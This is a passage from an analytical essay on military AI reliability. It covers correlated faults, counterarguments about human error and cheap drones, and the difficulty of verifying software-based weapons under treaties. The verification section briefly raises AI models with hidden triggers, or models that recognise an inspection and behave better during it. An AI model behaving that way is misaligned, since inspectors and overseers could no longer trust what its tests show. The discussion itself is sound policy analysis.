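Shared faults are also harder to measure. A single exercise with 100 drones provides up to 100 trials of the individual drone, but only one trial of a fault that affects them all under particular conditions. To show with 95% confidence that such a fault appears on fewer than 10% of occasions, an army would need 29 separate exercises in which the fault did not appear, all in conditions that represent the war it expects. An enemy who discovers the fault can also trigger it in every battle, however rarely it appeared in exercises.

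The US Navy entered the Second World War with shared faults of this kind in its Mark 14 torpedo. The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, and both its magnetic and contact detonators were defective. The Navy had run very few live tests before the war, and it took nearly two years after Pearl Harbor to correct all three problems. An estimate based on the number of boats and torpedoes would have greatly overstated the submarine fleet's strength.

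Software can introduce the same fault into many estimates, as it can into many weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West cite an Israeli program that used data from mobile phone masts to estimate how many civilians were near a target. It did not allow for phones that were switched off or out of power, or for children without phones. A long power cut would make the estimates too low across a district, so officers comparing them would notice nothing unusual.

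### When the replies hold

A common reply is that people make mistakes too. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a safety benchmark, mainly because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. That is a reason to compare people and machines carefully rather than to avoid comparing them. An army choosing between an analyst and a detector needs to know which makes fewer mistakes on the same images, and whether those mistakes coincide. Mistakes are more likely to coincide among copies of a program, which share nearly everything, than among analysts, who may share some bad habits. The reply is a good one if somebody has measured human and machine error under the same conditions. It is irrelevant to tasks that no person could do, such as steering an interceptor in its last second of flight.

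Others argue that only advantage over the enemy matters, so it would be foolish to wait for perfection. If one side has 100 drones of which 70% work, and the other has 50 of which 90% work, the first can expect 70 working drones against 45. This argument holds for combat between the two forces if failures are independent and the planner has a fair idea of both rates. It doesn't hold for accidents, because a false alarm that starts a nuclear war does just as much harm if the enemy's warning system is even less reliable.

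The reply also assumes that an advantage in battle helps to win the war. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, distinguish efficiency, which saves time and labour, from efficacy, which achieves the aim. Precision weapons made up 8% of American fire in the 1991 Gulf War and 68% in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Yet the 2003 precision strikes on senior Iraqi leaders failed to kill them and killed over 100 bystanders. In Afghanistan, years of targeted strikes did not stop the insurgents from retaking the country. Both wars failed partly for political reasons that no weapon could have removed, so they do not show that precision was useless, but they do show that a forecast can correctly predict a weapon's performance and still be wrong about the outcome of the war.

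The reply about cheap weapons is stronger. If a $500 drone hits 20% of the time, each hit costs $2,500 on average, compared with about $111,000 for a $100,000 missile that hits 90% of the time. Ten drones cost $5,000 and have an 89% chance of hitting at least once. Lindsay agrees that tolerance for error is the one condition of his eight that war seems to meet more easily, except in nuclear operations and hostage rescues.

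The calculation depends on failures being harmless and independent. A drone that misses must land in a field, not on a bus. A low price does not make failures independent. If the enemy jams the frequency that all ten drones use, they may all miss, and buying another thousand will not help.

The last reply is that reliability is improving. In some cases it clearly is, as Project Maven's overnight retraining for Ukraine suggests. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people first expect too much of a technology and later, once it has improved, trust it too little. Critics who rely on old failure rates may therefore be as mistaken as the early enthusiasts were. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, for instance, treats general AI as probably many decades away, a judgement that few would now make so confidently.

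But a better system may still cause more failures if people use it more. An army that makes 1,000 decisions with software that is wrong 10% of the time gets 100 wrong decisions. If the error rate falls to 2% and the army uses the software for 10,000 decisions, it gets 200. Enemies also adapt, as Russia apparently did when it changed how its missiles manoeuvred. The critics' objection is met only if the failure rate for the task in question falls faster than use grows, even while an enemy is trying to raise that rate.

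### Showing a rival what a model will do

A government that is satisfied with its own system may still need to convince another government. Treaty verification has traditionally relied on physical objects. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, though the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Both governments could check the instrument, and a missile could not change from one type to the other overnight.

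Software has no such physical signature. The Arms Control Association's *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies* points out that inspectors have no object to track. An update that takes minutes can make a drone that waits for an operator's approval attack without it. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program and check it later. A matching fingerprint would show that the file had not changed, but not what the program would do in an untested situation.

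Inspectors could also run trials of their own choosing. If 299 trials produced no violation, they could rule out a violation rate of 1% or more in similar conditions, but not a hidden trigger or a model that recognises an inspection and behaves better during it. Examining the model's internal numbers would not rule these out either, because methods for interpreting them cannot yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

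Openness also carries a military risk. A state wants its rival to believe that the state's weapons will not attack by mistake but will work if ordered to. Full access to the model would help the rival check the first claim, but it would also help the rival find camouflage that defeats the weapon. The 2021 commission, in its chapter on autonomous weapons, called arms control for AI weapons technically unverifiable at present and recommended research on ways to show that a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive details.

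The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports that the commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because it thought a ban would deny the United States and its allies the weapons' benefits. The commission supported a joint pledge that only people will authorise the use of nuclear weapons, even though nobody could verify it. It reasoned that each country has less cause to build a risky automatic system if it believes the others are not building one. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control over nuclear weapons. Such a pledge may be worth having, but it is weakest in a crisis, when each side has most reason to doubt the other.

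Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for binding limits, and suggest measures that build confidence through openness and cooperation. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War one on incidents at sea. If a drone crossed a border because of a software error, the government that owned it could quickly explain this through an agreed channel. The other government would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, though a record of honest reports about smaller incidents would make it more credible.

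Limits on hardware would be easier to check. Horowitz describes the fear that countries will put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines, with nobody on board to question an order or notice a fault. Inspectors could see whether bombers had cockpits and count those without them. They would still have to trust that the bombers with cockpits would carry crews in wartime.
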